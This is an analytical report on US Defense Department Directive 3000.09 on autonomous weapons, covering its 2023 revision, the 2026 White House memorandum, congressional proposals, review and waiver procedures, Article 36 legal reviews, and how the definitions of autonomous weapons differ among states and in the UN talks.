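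The 2023 text is least clear about weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. The 2012 text exempted supervised defensive weapons from senior review only on crewed platforms and installations, and the 2023 revision extended the exemption to remotely piloted and autonomous vehicles. A gun on an uncrewed boat can therefore shoot down incoming missiles without having gone through that review, as long as an operator can intervene. An operator cannot intervene if jamming cuts the link. The definition of an operator-supervised weapon requires that operators be able to intervene even when the weapon system fails, and degraded communications count as a cause of failure. A strict reading could therefore deny the exemption to a gun that keeps firing without a link. But a gun that shut down whenever it lost contact would leave the boat defenceless whenever an enemy jammed the link.

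The rule on autonomous modes therefore covers most of the same behaviour as the lost-link rule. It applies to behaviour that designers intend, but sets no firm limit on what a drone may do by mistake once its operator can no longer reach it.

### Was the 2023 revision only a clarification?

The revision was the directive's first major update since 2012, according to Scharre (2023) in *NOTEWORTHY*, a commentary by the former official who had led the drafting of the original. In *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, an official Pentagon news article, Garamone (2023) wrote that "the core of the directive remains unchanged" and attributed the changes to new technology, a reorganised department and a different security environment. The text grew from 15 pages to 24, with added ethical principles, a flow chart and a working group to advise on reviews, but advocates and experts told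 Breaking Defense that it placed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

This description is fair for the main threshold and most of the new wording. It fits the definition of a specific target group less well, since that definition could move a weapon from the semi-autonomous category to the autonomous one. It does not fit the removal of the lost-link rule, which deleted a design requirement rather than clarifying it.

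Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that much had stayed the same, but saw this as a fault. Under the heading "Similar Shortcomings", it noted that the new directive kept the old definition of an autonomous weapon system. It also noted that the directive does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active role in the use of armed drones. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic called for transparent reviews, sparing use of waivers, and both a national law and an international treaty to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

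An internal Pentagon order cannot bind another agency, so better drafting could not have met the objection about the CIA. The Pentagon could have addressed the criticism about transparency, which still applies. In June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reported that the department had said little about how it applies the directive to specific weapons. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often officials have had to decide the borderline cases.

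### The 2026 memorandum and the missing update

NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 on AI in national security, gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews after that. The first two versions of the directive were just over ten years apart. Yearly reviews could keep the definitions closer to the technology, but if a weapon takes several years to develop, the definitions might change before troops receive it.

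The memorandum does not propose new definitions. The update must promote "deliberate adoption" of AI without weakening the chain of command, and must follow the administration's wider AI policy. That policy calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, so it could justify either fewer reviews or stricter ones.

The memorandum omits the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Its nearest substitute is "controllability", which it defines as being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A weapon could choose its own targets and still meet that standard if somebody could monitor it and step in, but a drone without a link would not meet it because nobody could do either. A strict reading of the definition would therefore be a reason to restore something like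 the lost-link rule.

Responsibility stays with commanders and agency heads. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz) discusses a memorandum that places accountability in the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. The existing directive likewise relies on Pentagon officials to classify and approve weapons.

No updated directive was public in early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may have finished one without releasing it. NSPM-11 provides for a classified annex, but the Pentagon cleared both earlier versions of the directive for public release.

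Plans for using the weapons have meanwhile moved ahead. Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that officials had set a timetable for the new command. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed the command two months before the memo.

### The response in Congress

A week after the memorandum, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth about the speed of the rewrite. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that an adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon to cause such an incident, so that the host country would restrict American access to its bases or airspace. He asked six questions, including how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and whether the Pentagon had briefed allies about autonomous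 weapons on their territory, and requested answers by 26 June.

The letter praised the existing directive for keeping weapons "geographically delimited in use", a limit the drafters had added only in 2023. None of the letter's questions concerned the definitions, although a looser definition of a specific target group could exempt weapons from senior review even if the review itself did not change.

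The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. But it would also write the directive's review process into law, so the Pentagon could no longer abolish that process by issuing a new directive.

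The draft kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and tried to give it more content. Weapons would have to:

- allow human operators to supervise them
- include a way to intervene or end an attack
- have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control
- give controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection

These requirements go further than either version of the directive, because the Senate draft would require supervision generally, while the directive treats it as a feature of one category of autonomous weapon. Applied literally, they would be hard to reconcile with a homing missile that nobody can recall or a drone designed to continue its mission under jamming. They could also restore the lost-link rule in a stricter form, since a drone that attacked even a previously selected target while out of contact would be acting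 without supervision. Officials would more likely interpret the requirements flexibly, as they have interpreted "appropriate".

The committee also proposed a repository of incidents, including near misses, and a ban on using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to check that weapons work as anticipated against adaptive enemies, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

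Much of the language came from a bill that the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons introduced on 8 June. The committee also used substantial parts of a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly. Kelly had introduced *S. 4682* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill on human judgment in the use of force, the day before the White House issued its memorandum. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) described his aim as keeping human authority over lethal force. The committee's text would require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". A commander can be responsible for an attack without having chosen its target, so this phrase does not require a person to approve each strike either.

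A subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee drafted its own section to update the policy and extend it to AI that helps plan attacks. In the autumn, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged legislators to put robust safeguards in the final bill.

The 8 December text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a joint explanatory statement, which usually accompanies a compromise between the two chambers. Its procurement and research titles have sections on standards for autonomous defences against small drones and on autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels. No section heading in those titles mentions human judgment, an incident repository or Directive 3000.09. The Senate's provisions may still have survived, because they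 could appear much later in the bill, where the House subcommittee had placed its own policy update (section 1513).

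## What the classification triggers: senior approval and legal weapons reviews

If the Pentagon classes a weapon as autonomous, senior officials normally have to approve it before formal development and again before fielding. Lawyers must also review every new weapon, autonomous or not. They decide only whether troops could lawfully use it, and senior officials can still reject a lawful weapon that they think is unreliable or unwise.

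### Which weapons escape senior review

The Department of Defense reduces the decision to a flow chart with four yes-or-no questions:

- Is the weapon intended only for semi-autonomous use, or close enough to one that has already passed senior review?
- Is it an operator-supervised weapon that defends crewed platforms or staffed installations against equipment, such as missiles, in a sudden or overwhelming attack?
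- Is it an operator-supervised weapon that defends uncrewed vehicles or vessels against equipment?
- Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, as a radar jammer does?

A single "yes" sends the weapon through ordinary procurement instead. Weapons already covered by an earlier approval are exempt, as are four other categories: semi-autonomous weapons, defences for crewed sites and platforms, defences for uncrewed vehicles, and non-lethal devices such as jammers.

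The exemption for crewed sites exists because a salvo of missiles can arrive faster than a crew can approve each shot. In 2012 the weapon had to be in the same place as the people it protected, which Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, explained let somebody shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. Since 2023 the exemption has also covered "networked defense", in which the supervisor may be far from the weapon. Breaking Defense took this to mean that the weapon could still fire if the network failed and nobody was on site. That could save lives if an enemy jammed the network before an attack, but the weapon could also kill people by firing in error, as Patriot launchers did in 2003. However, as with guns on uncrewed boats, a strict reading of "operator-supervised" would rule out firing under those conditions.

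The exemption for uncrewed vehicles is looser still because, as Scharre noticed, it is not restricted to local defence against time-critical or saturation attacks. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work". He imagined a robot dog that carries supplies and has an autonomous cannon for self-defence. If the dog wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them, and the cannon would not have needed senior approval. A commander who sent the dog out to look for tanks would struggle to call that defence, but the directive does not say how close or threatening a target must be.

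The military service or agency that wants the weapon is responsible for submitting it for review. Before 2023, according to Scharre, nothing in the procurement process required officials to consider whether a weapon needed senior review. They now have to record why a weapon is exempt. A working group can advise them, but only on request, and it does not make the decision. Human Rights Watch asked which person or agency determines that a review is necessary, and the 2023 text still does not assign that decision to a single office.

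### The two approvals

Three officials must agree before formal development: the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the research chief. What they have to verify changes from plans to results:

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
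|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate levels of it | Equipment, training and procedures have demonstrably allowed it |
| Time and area | The weapon keeps within intended limits, or else stops or obtains further input | Not on the list |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and planned use account for it | Not on the list |
| Failure and tampering | The design minimises the danger | Safeguards are in place, and staff monitor changes in environment, data and use |
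| Testing | Adequate plans exist | Tests assess performance in realistic conditions and show that staff can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Operators | Not on the list | Training is adequate and the controls are easy to understand |
| AI | Plans exist to follow the Pentagon's ethical principles | Use will follow those principles |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

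Scharre considered the check on non-targets an important addition, because much of the worry about autonomous weapons is that they will hit the wrong thing. But the check requires only that the design account for this risk in line with what commanders and operators intend. The directive sets no maximum error rate and leaves the research chief to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

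"Formal development" begins only after most early design work, so laboratory prototypes don't need senior review. "Fielding" means any operational use, including the use of a prototype. A unit that takes an experimental drone into combat therefore needs the second approval, even if it calls the mission an experiment.

### Waivers

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive senior review "in cases of urgent military need", a phrase the directive does not define. Scharre called this "an escape clause", and Human Rights Watch counted it among the policy's significant loopholes. The 2012 text listed three officials who "may request" a waiver, joined by "and". The 2023 text lists four, joined by "or", so any one of them can now request a waiver alone.

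The Department of Defense stated in 2012 that a waiver could not lift the requirement for a legal review. The 2023 waiver clause has no such exception. Read literally, it allows the Deputy Secretary to waive everything in the section on senior review, including senior officials' duty to verify that the legal review is complete.

The legal review is still required under a waiver. Another part of the 2023 directive requires the military services to have lawyers review these weapons, as do separate Pentagon orders, and the waiver clause does not cover that part or the rules on testing. However, a waiver can now remove the requirement that three senior officials confirm the legal review has taken place. That confirmation may be worth having in an emergency, since a hurried programme is most likely to skip a step.

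The defence act for fiscal year 2026 now requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of issuing a waiver, according to the text in the collection of AI laws kept by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last. It must be unclassified, but the Pentagon may add a classified annex.

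### How often officials have used the senior review

The Pentagon has never publicly named a weapon that went through senior review. In March 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that "no weapon has been required to undergo" it. The news site suggested two possible explanations, that no programme had met the conditions or that those that did had received waivers. The first is quite plausible, because the exemptions and the exclusion of early research could let a military build semi-autonomous missiles, defensive guns and experimental drones for years without triggering a review.

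Officials became less forthcoming after the 2023 revision. At a briefing for civil society groups that January, one was asked about past reviews and declined to comment on individual weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) recounts months of similar answers. The exception was a senior Pentagon expert who said in August 2023 that "we have started that process" and that the details were classified. The expert may have meant that officials were reviewing a particular weapon, or only that they had begun to apply the new procedure.

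Some members of Congress probably know more than the public about approvals, because the defence act for fiscal year 2025 requires the Pentagon to send the defence committees a yearly report on lethal autonomous weapons. According to the text reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, the report must list every such weapon that senior officials have approved under the directive and every one that received a waiver, with dates. The Congressional Research Service says this requirement expires at the end of 2029. The public record shows no approvals, but that is weak evidence that there have been none since 2019.

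### The legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, applies to "a new weapon, means or method of warfare". A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts one must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Buchan (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that this is one of the few rules of the law of armed conflict that apply in peacetime as well as in war.

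The obligation binds the more than 170 states that have joined the Protocol. The United States, Israel and India have not joined, but the United States has required legal reviews under its own rules since 1974. Article 36 covers rifles, remotely piloted drones and autonomous munitions. It lists no exclusions, so it also covers mines, which Directive 3000.09 excludes. Buchan draws attention to software that can attack an enemy's computer networks autonomously, which the directive also excludes.

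Far fewer states are known to carry out reviews than have promised to. The Stockholm institute SIPRI (2017), which studies arms and conflict, found that "only a very limited number of states" were known to have a formal procedure. That finding is nine years old, and the true number is uncertain because Article 36 does not require states to publish their reviews or even announce that they conduct them. It also does not specify how to organise a review, and SIPRI compiled a compendium of national procedures partly so that other states could copy them.

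Britain and Australia have both described their legal reviews of weapons. The British Ministry of Defence published its account in 2016. Military lawyers at the ministry's doctrine centre advise at successive stages of a purchase, so they can object before the government has spent most of the money. They consider whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, whether troops can aim it at a specific military target, and whether it would severely damage the environment. They also consider how the law is likely to develop, because a weapon may stay in service for 40 years.

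Australia explained its legal weapons reviews at the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in 2018. Its lawyers first decide whether the item is a weapon, means or method of warfare, and then apply much the same prohibitions as the British. In 2019 the Australian government described the review as one part of a longer "system of control" that also includes design, testing, training, orders for a particular mission, and evaluation after use.

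Neither state has a separate legal procedure for autonomous weapons, but autonomy changes what the lawyers need to know. A lawyer who reviews a rifle does not have to predict whether a soldier will shoot a civilian, because the soldier makes that decision later and answers for it. If a drone picks its own targets, part of the decision is already in the software when the lawyer reviews the drone. The lawyer therefore needs to know how often the drone mistakes a tractor for a tank, and in what weather and traffic.

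This is difficult because nobody can list every situation the weapon will meet. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), which promotes the law of armed conflict, stresses that such weapons strike in response to their surroundings and to "generalized target profiles". The user therefore cannot know in advance exactly who or what they will hit, or when and where. A review can deal with some of this uncertainty by attaching conditions. For instance, lawyers might clear a munition for use against radars at sea but not in a port. Its lawful use then depends on commanders keeping to those conditions.

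The ICRC also wants new binding rules, with clear prohibitions and restrictions. One practical reason for them is that each state reviews its own weapons, usually in secret, so two states could reach opposite conclusions about the same munition without either having to explain its decision.

### When a software update needs a new review

A software update alone can give a remotely operated weapon new abilities. In the United States, whether the update leads to senior review depends on whether it adds an autonomous mode, and hardly at all on how much code it changes. Even a small patch could trigger the review, and engineers could rewrite most of a semi-autonomous weapon's software without triggering it.

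After an autonomous weapon passes senior review, a modified version needs two new approvals if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those of the approved weapon, so that the earlier approval doesn't cover it. The 2012 directive had no such test, and Scharre called its addition "particularly consequential".

The word "substantially" leaves officials a lot of discretion, and the scope of the first approval may matter more. An update that adds a new model of tank is probably covered if officials approved the drone for attacking "armoured vehicles", but may not be if they approved it for two named models. Developers therefore have a reason to describe their weapon broadly in the first request, although a broad description gives reviewers more to test and object to.

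The directive compares a modified weapon with the version officials approved, not the previous update. This guards against a common way of avoiding review, in which a developer releases a series of small updates that together produce a very different weapon. The comparison only works if somebody keeps a precise record of the approved version and measures each update against it.

Article 36 does not mention modification, so an altered weapon requires a legal review only if it counts as "new". Under 2006 ICRC guidance, a weapon counts as new if a modification alters its function, or if it is modified after passing a legal review. In practice, lawyers have to judge whether their earlier conclusion still holds. A change in the weapon's accuracy or likely surroundings can affect that judgment even if the weapon stays under remote control.

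The Pentagon's own rule on legal reviews is broader than its test for senior review. The Department of Defense requires a legal review of the "intended acquisition, procurement, or modification" of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, without the word "substantially". For minor updates, lawyers can presumably confirm in a short note that their earlier advice stands. The likely results for a remotely piloted armed drone are:

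| Update | US senior review | Legal review |
|---|---|---|
| A more stable video link | No | Earlier advice should stand |
| Better tracking of a vehicle the pilot has chosen | No | Short check, mainly for new kinds of error |
| Software that points out likely tanks to the pilot | No | Fuller review, since a wrong label could lead the pilot to attack civilians |
| A mode for finding and attacking tanks after the link fails | Yes | Full review |
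| Lorries added to the targets of that approved mode | Yes, if they fall outside the approval | Full review, since many lorries are civilian |

The two systems differ most on the third update. It may influence the pilot's decisions more than anything else in the drone, but senior officials never have to see it.

Arming a drone raises a similar problem. Human Rights Watch recalled criticism that early armed drones escaped proper review because they entered service as unarmed surveillance aircraft, and suggested that the 2023 rules on modifications might address it. The rules do so only in part, because a surveillance drone that is later fitted with missiles is still exempt from senior review if the pilot chooses every target, though the legal review would apply.

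A weapon's surroundings can also change while its software stays the same. For example, an enemy might start covering its lorries with panels that make them look like tanks, or the fighting might move from a desert into a city. The "substantially differ" test applies to modified versions of a weapon, so it arguably does not cover an unmodified weapon in a new situation. A separate rule requires the services to monitor changes in the operational environment that call for more testing, but more testing does not oblige the three senior officials to reconsider their approval.

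### Weapons that keep learning

Most machine-learning software learns during development, and engineers then freeze its settings before releasing it. If they retrain it on new data, they produce a new version that testers can compare with the old one. A weapon that kept learning in the field would be much harder to assess, because its behaviour could change after legal review and approval without anyone releasing an update.

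The directive does not prohibit such a weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service, any change to a system's operating state, including one that results from machine learning, would require new tests of its safety features. The 2023 text is slightly more flexible than that. It calls for "appropriate" testing by the best available methods, as the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation directs. The 2012 version required a regression test, which repeats earlier tests after a change to see whether anything that used to work has broken. Scharre welcomed the flexibility of the new text because the technology is changing so fast.

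People who want frequent updates can reply that testing need not be a single event. Engineers could keep a large library of trial scenes with tanks, ambulances, tractors and decoys, and run every new version through all of them overnight. They would not release a version that mistook more ambulances for tanks than the approved one did. A new version could then reach troops within days, after more trials than many older weapons faced. The directive encourages this by promoting automated tests and requiring proof that staff can reprogram the weapon quickly before it is fielded.

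The reply is convincing for software that arrives in separate versions, as long as the library resembles the places where troops will use the weapon. It is less convincing if the weapon changes during a mission, when nobody can test it. Tests also cannot settle how many mistakes are acceptable, so officials and lawyers would have to decide that beforehand, along with which changes engineers may make without asking them again. For example, they could allow retraining that improves the recognition of approved targets but require a new review before the weapon attacks anything else. Any learning in the field would have to stay within the same limits, and until somebody can demonstrate that it does, locking the weapon's settings before each mission is safer.

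Continuous testing also needs people to do it. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes how the Government Accountability Office, which investigates spending for Congress, surveyed 10 officials, each involved in a different military AI project. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, and four reported that their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI. The survey was small and covered surveillance and planning tools as well as weapons, and some projects were at an early stage. Even so, monitoring is hard to add later if nobody has planned how to collect the data.

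The Reed–Coons bill, published by the Office of Senator Coons (2026), would require the Pentagon to ensure that personnel "consistently monitor any deployed" autonomous weapon that uses AI. The Pentagon's operational testing office sets the standards for collecting data from weapons in service, and it faces a large budget cut.

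## Definitions used by other states and in the United Nations talks

Directive 3000.09 binds only the Pentagon, but its wording has spread. *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, an article published by the US Air Force's Air University, traces the most common definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system to the directive's 2012 text. Several governments, however, require a weapon to do much more than choose and attack a target before they count it as autonomous. United Nations negotiators have had to find wording that supporters of either definition could accept.

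### Britain and "higher-level intent"

The British Ministry of Defence set the best-known high threshold for calling a system autonomous in a 2011 doctrine note, *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, and kept it in new doctrine in 2017. The definition requires an autonomous system to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Such a system perceives its surroundings, works out how to achieve what its commander wants, and chooses among several courses of action without depending on human oversight. An automated system, by contrast, follows programmed rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict its behaviour.

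Suppose an officer orders an aircraft to stop the enemy using a certain bridge until Friday. The aircraft would be autonomous in the British sense only if it could grasp the purpose of the order and decide whether to destroy the bridge, block the road or attack the lorries. A drone that hunts for any tank in a valley would only be automated. The 2011 note predicted that people would start to describe machines with very complex rules as autonomous, but it classed these machines as automated as long as they logically followed their rules and lacked a human level of situational understanding.

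Because the threshold was so high, the ministry could truthfully say that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. In April 2018 the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence objected that the definition was "out of step" with those of most other governments, and that this limited Britain's part in the international debate. The committee recommended bringing the definition into line with the others, but the government replied that it had no plans to change it.

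In *Proceed with Caution* (2023), a second Lords committee asked the government to adopt a working definition of an autonomous weapon system. The government had none by then and declined to adopt one. Its policy relies instead on a 2022 statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, which requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person can provide this by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its limits beforehand.

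Britain's definition has therefore shifted its focus from the machine's intelligence to the person's role. In September 2026 Britain also joined a consensus on a United Nations definition based on the verbs "identify", "select" and "engage". That text is provisional and does not oblige the ministry to rewrite its doctrine. Critics in Britain now focus on practice. In *Autonomous military targeting*, a commentary for the charity Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) raised concerns about human control in Britain's targeting plans and about the ministry's failure to record civilian harm.

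### NATO and France

NATO's glossary defines an autonomous system as one that "decides and acts to accomplish desired goals, within defined parameters", based on acquired knowledge and "an evolving situational awareness". Under this definition, the system follows a course that is "optimal but potentially unpredictable".

NATO's definition is general enough to cover a supply lorry as well as a missile. It requires less of a machine than the British definition does, because a machine can pursue goals within parameters without understanding why anybody set them. But including unpredictability causes a problem. If a navy tested a weapon until its crews could predict everything it did, the weapon would become less autonomous by NATO's standard, even though it still chose its own targets. The word "optimal" causes a similar problem, because a machine can choose its own actions and still choose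 badly.

France divides lethal systems into two classes. In proposals to the Geneva talks in 2021, it described fully autonomous systems as acting without human supervision or any link to a chain of command. Such a system would set its own objectives, or change its original programme or mission without a person validating the change. France has renounced these weapons. A partially autonomous system may identify, classify and engage targets, but within a framework that commanders have set and under their responsibility. France wants to remain free to develop such systems, subject to rules.

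The French terms can mislead readers who know the American ones. Under US policy, a drone that searches an area and attacks any tank it finds is an autonomous weapon system, and commentators often call it fully autonomous. In French usage it is partially autonomous, because it cannot change its own mission. A French promise never to build fully autonomous weapons would therefore still allow France to build most of the weapons the Pentagon puts through senior review.

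### China's five characteristics

China submitted a paper to the Geneva talks in 2018 that listed five basic characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon system:

- lethality, meaning a payload sufficient to kill
- autonomy, meaning no human intervention or control "during the entire process of executing a task"
- "impossibility for termination", meaning that nobody can stop the device once it has started
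- "indiscriminate effect", meaning that it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets
- evolution, meaning that it learns from its environment and expands its functions beyond human expectations

China presented these characteristics as a set, so a weapon must have all of them to meet the definition. Few commanders would want such a weapon, because it would be as dangerous to its owners as to the enemy. The law of armed conflict also already prohibits weapons that strike regardless of their target. A ban on this class would therefore restrict China very little.

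In 2022 China submitted another paper that divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable systems. The unacceptable systems have much the same five characteristics. The acceptable systems may be highly autonomous but always remain under human control, comply with the law of armed conflict, and allow people to suspend them at any time.

This was an advance, because China's position now covered weapons that armies might actually use. However, some weapons fall into neither the unacceptable class nor the acceptable one. A munition that distinguishes radars from other objects and never learns lacks two of the five characteristics of an unacceptable weapon, but if nobody can recall it after launch, it is not acceptable either. Many homing missiles also fall into neither class, and China has not explained what rule applies to them.

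### The ICRC's definition by function

Like the Pentagon, the International Committee of the Red Cross defines autonomous weapons by what they do, but without the Pentagon's exclusions. In 2016 it described them as weapons with autonomy in their "critical functions", meaning selecting and attacking targets. Its 2021 definition is weapons that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". A person activates the weapon, which then strikes by itself when its sensors detect something that matches a general profile, such as the heat and shape of a tank.

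The ICRC accepts that even a mine is a rudimentary autonomous weapon, because a footstep or a vehicle's weight sets it off and nobody chooses the victim.

The ICRC's definition is too wide to work as a list of prohibited weapons, and the ICRC wants a treaty to ban only two kinds of autonomous weapon, those whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict and those that target people. The treaty would restrict the rest. In its working paper for the August 2026 session of the talks, the ICRC proposed limiting the targets of these remaining weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and air-defence radars. A civilian lorry carrying ammunition may also be a lawful target, but a sensor can hardly distinguish it from other lorries.

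### The definition in the UN talks

The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that deals with particular weapons in separate protocols. The parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts, open to all the parties and chaired by the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, met formally for 30 days to discuss what an agreement might contain. Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, wrote that the two main disagreements were over how to define such weapons and how to ensure human control.

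The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. According to the lawyer Aurel Sari's post *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) on EJIL: Talk!, paragraph 25 describes a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" in a way that causes loss of life, without "intervention by a human being operating the system". The parties call this a working characterization because several did not want to commit to a definition.

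#### Identify, select and engage

The drafters changed the verbs in the definition several times. A draft of November 2024 covered systems that could identify or select a target, or both, and then engage it. By September 2025 the text had only "select and engage". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a newsletter from a disarmament group that follows the talks, reported that whether to include "identify" was among the week's most debated issues. The Chair then restored the word, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the negotiating draft of 18 December, refers to a system that "can identify, select, and engage a target".

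Adding a verb to a definition's list joined by "and" narrows the range of weapons it covers. If an analyst marks twelve vehicles on a video feed as enemy tanks, and a munition then chooses three of them and destroys them, the munition is at least arguably autonomous under "select and engage". Under "identify, select and engage", its makers could argue that it is not, because a person did the identifying. A state that wanted narrow rules would therefore have reason to keep "identify". Accuracy is also a reasonable argument for keeping it, because working out what an object is may be the step at which a machine is most likely to make a lethal mistake.

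The choice between "and" and "or" has larger effects. If any one of the three functions were enough, the definition would cover software that only identifies targets. It would also cover many missiles already in service, such as those that steer themselves onto a ship that a person has picked. If all three functions were required, a system would fall outside the definition whenever a person performed one of them. SIPRI, commenting on an earlier version of the draft, noted that it would not cover AI systems that advise people on targets. The November 2024 wording was a compromise that required the system to engage the target itself and to perform at least one of the two earlier functions.

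The December 2025 draft specified that a system stays within the description even if a human operator "sets the parameters of the target(s)". Without that wording, a developer could have claimed that a munition fell outside the description because the person who loaded a tank's heat signature into it had already identified the target.

#### Targets that people have chosen

The final text keeps that idea but excludes a system from its description if the people planning or carrying out an attack decide the specific target and the timing, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report on the outcome of the talks.

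In a session for which the United Nations has published a machine-made transcript, In den Bosch explained how the group understood the term "specific group of targets". It means a group that the people involved have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. The exclusion does not apply if they give the system only a category and the system decides which objects in that category to attack. This is very close to the "specific target group" in the Pentagon's 2023 directive, and it leaves the same doubt about a formation that scatters.

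The reference to timing may make the UN exclusion narrower than the American one. US policy classes a munition that spends an hour looking for one particular lorry as semi-autonomous if its users have good grounds to expect it to find that lorry. Under the UN text, somebody could object that people chose the lorry but left the moment of attack to the machine. The strength of that objection depends on whether "timing" means the second of impact or the period in which the attack may happen. A sensible reading would allow some margin, since nobody who fires a long-range missile knows exactly when it will hit.

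#### Capability instead of intention

The Chair was firmer in telling delegates that the words "is capable of" govern the whole description, and that it does not depend on the purpose the system was designed for or on its primary function. The group had considered proposals to include such criteria and had not adopted them.

In US practice, a drone that can hunt tanks alone avoids senior review if its users require it to wait for approval before every strike, because nobody intends it to attack unaided. On the Chair's reading of the UN text, the same drone is a lethal autonomous weapon system because it can attack unaided. Under this reading, a commander's order cannot move a weapon from one class to another. The definition would then also cover a great many weapons, including some that no soldier has ever used autonomously.

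The capability test is hard to reconcile with the exclusion for targets chosen by people. A drone that can find its own targets keeps that ability when its operator picks one for it, so if capability decides whether it is a lethal autonomous weapon, the exclusion would exclude almost nothing. If the exclusion decides, the same drone could be a lethal autonomous weapon on one mission and an ordinary weapon on the next, depending on whether people chose its target. The Chair asked states to read the passages "together and consistently" but did not explain how.

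Sari also found the opening words unclear. Earlier drafts referred to components that were "functionally integrated", which suggested that a part counted only if the weapon needed it. A military weather station can send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without the data, so the station would not have been part of the weapon. The new phrase, "operating together", is looser. The Chair said the meaning was the same. Sari doubted it, because in a modern network one sensor may detect an object, a second confirm it and a third node launch the strike, and the combination can change from one attack to the next. If the phrase is read literally, a sensor or a data-processing system might be part of an autonomous weapon merely because it can send the weapon data. States might then have to include it in a legal weapons review, and Sari thought it unclear whether anybody had intended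 that.

### One old weapon under each definition

The Israeli Harpy, which attacks any radar whose signal matches its stored library, shows how far apart these definitions are.

| Definition | Deciding question | Result for the Harpy |
|---|---|---|
| US directive | Does it select and engage targets without further operator intervention? | Autonomous |
| British doctrine, 2011 and 2017 | Does it understand higher-level intent? | Automated |
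| NATO glossary | Does it decide from acquired knowledge and evolving awareness, perhaps unpredictably? | Doubtful, probably not autonomous |
| France | Can it set or change its own mission? | Partially autonomous |
| China, 2018 | Does it have all five characteristics? | Not a lethal autonomous weapon, since it neither learns nor attacks indiscriminately |
| China, 2022 | Is it indiscriminate and evolving, or always under human control? | Not unacceptable, and acceptable only if people can suspend it at any time |
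| ICRC | Does it select and apply force to targets without human intervention? | Autonomous |
| UN working text, 2026 | Is it capable of identifying, selecting and lethally engaging a target alone? | Lethal autonomous weapon, unless people chose the specific target and timing |

The Harpy's defenders and critics could agree on every technical detail and still classify it differently. The NATO entry is the least certain because the Harpy has a sort of awareness, in that it responds to what it detects, and its users cannot know which radar it will strike. However, it applies one fixed rule throughout.

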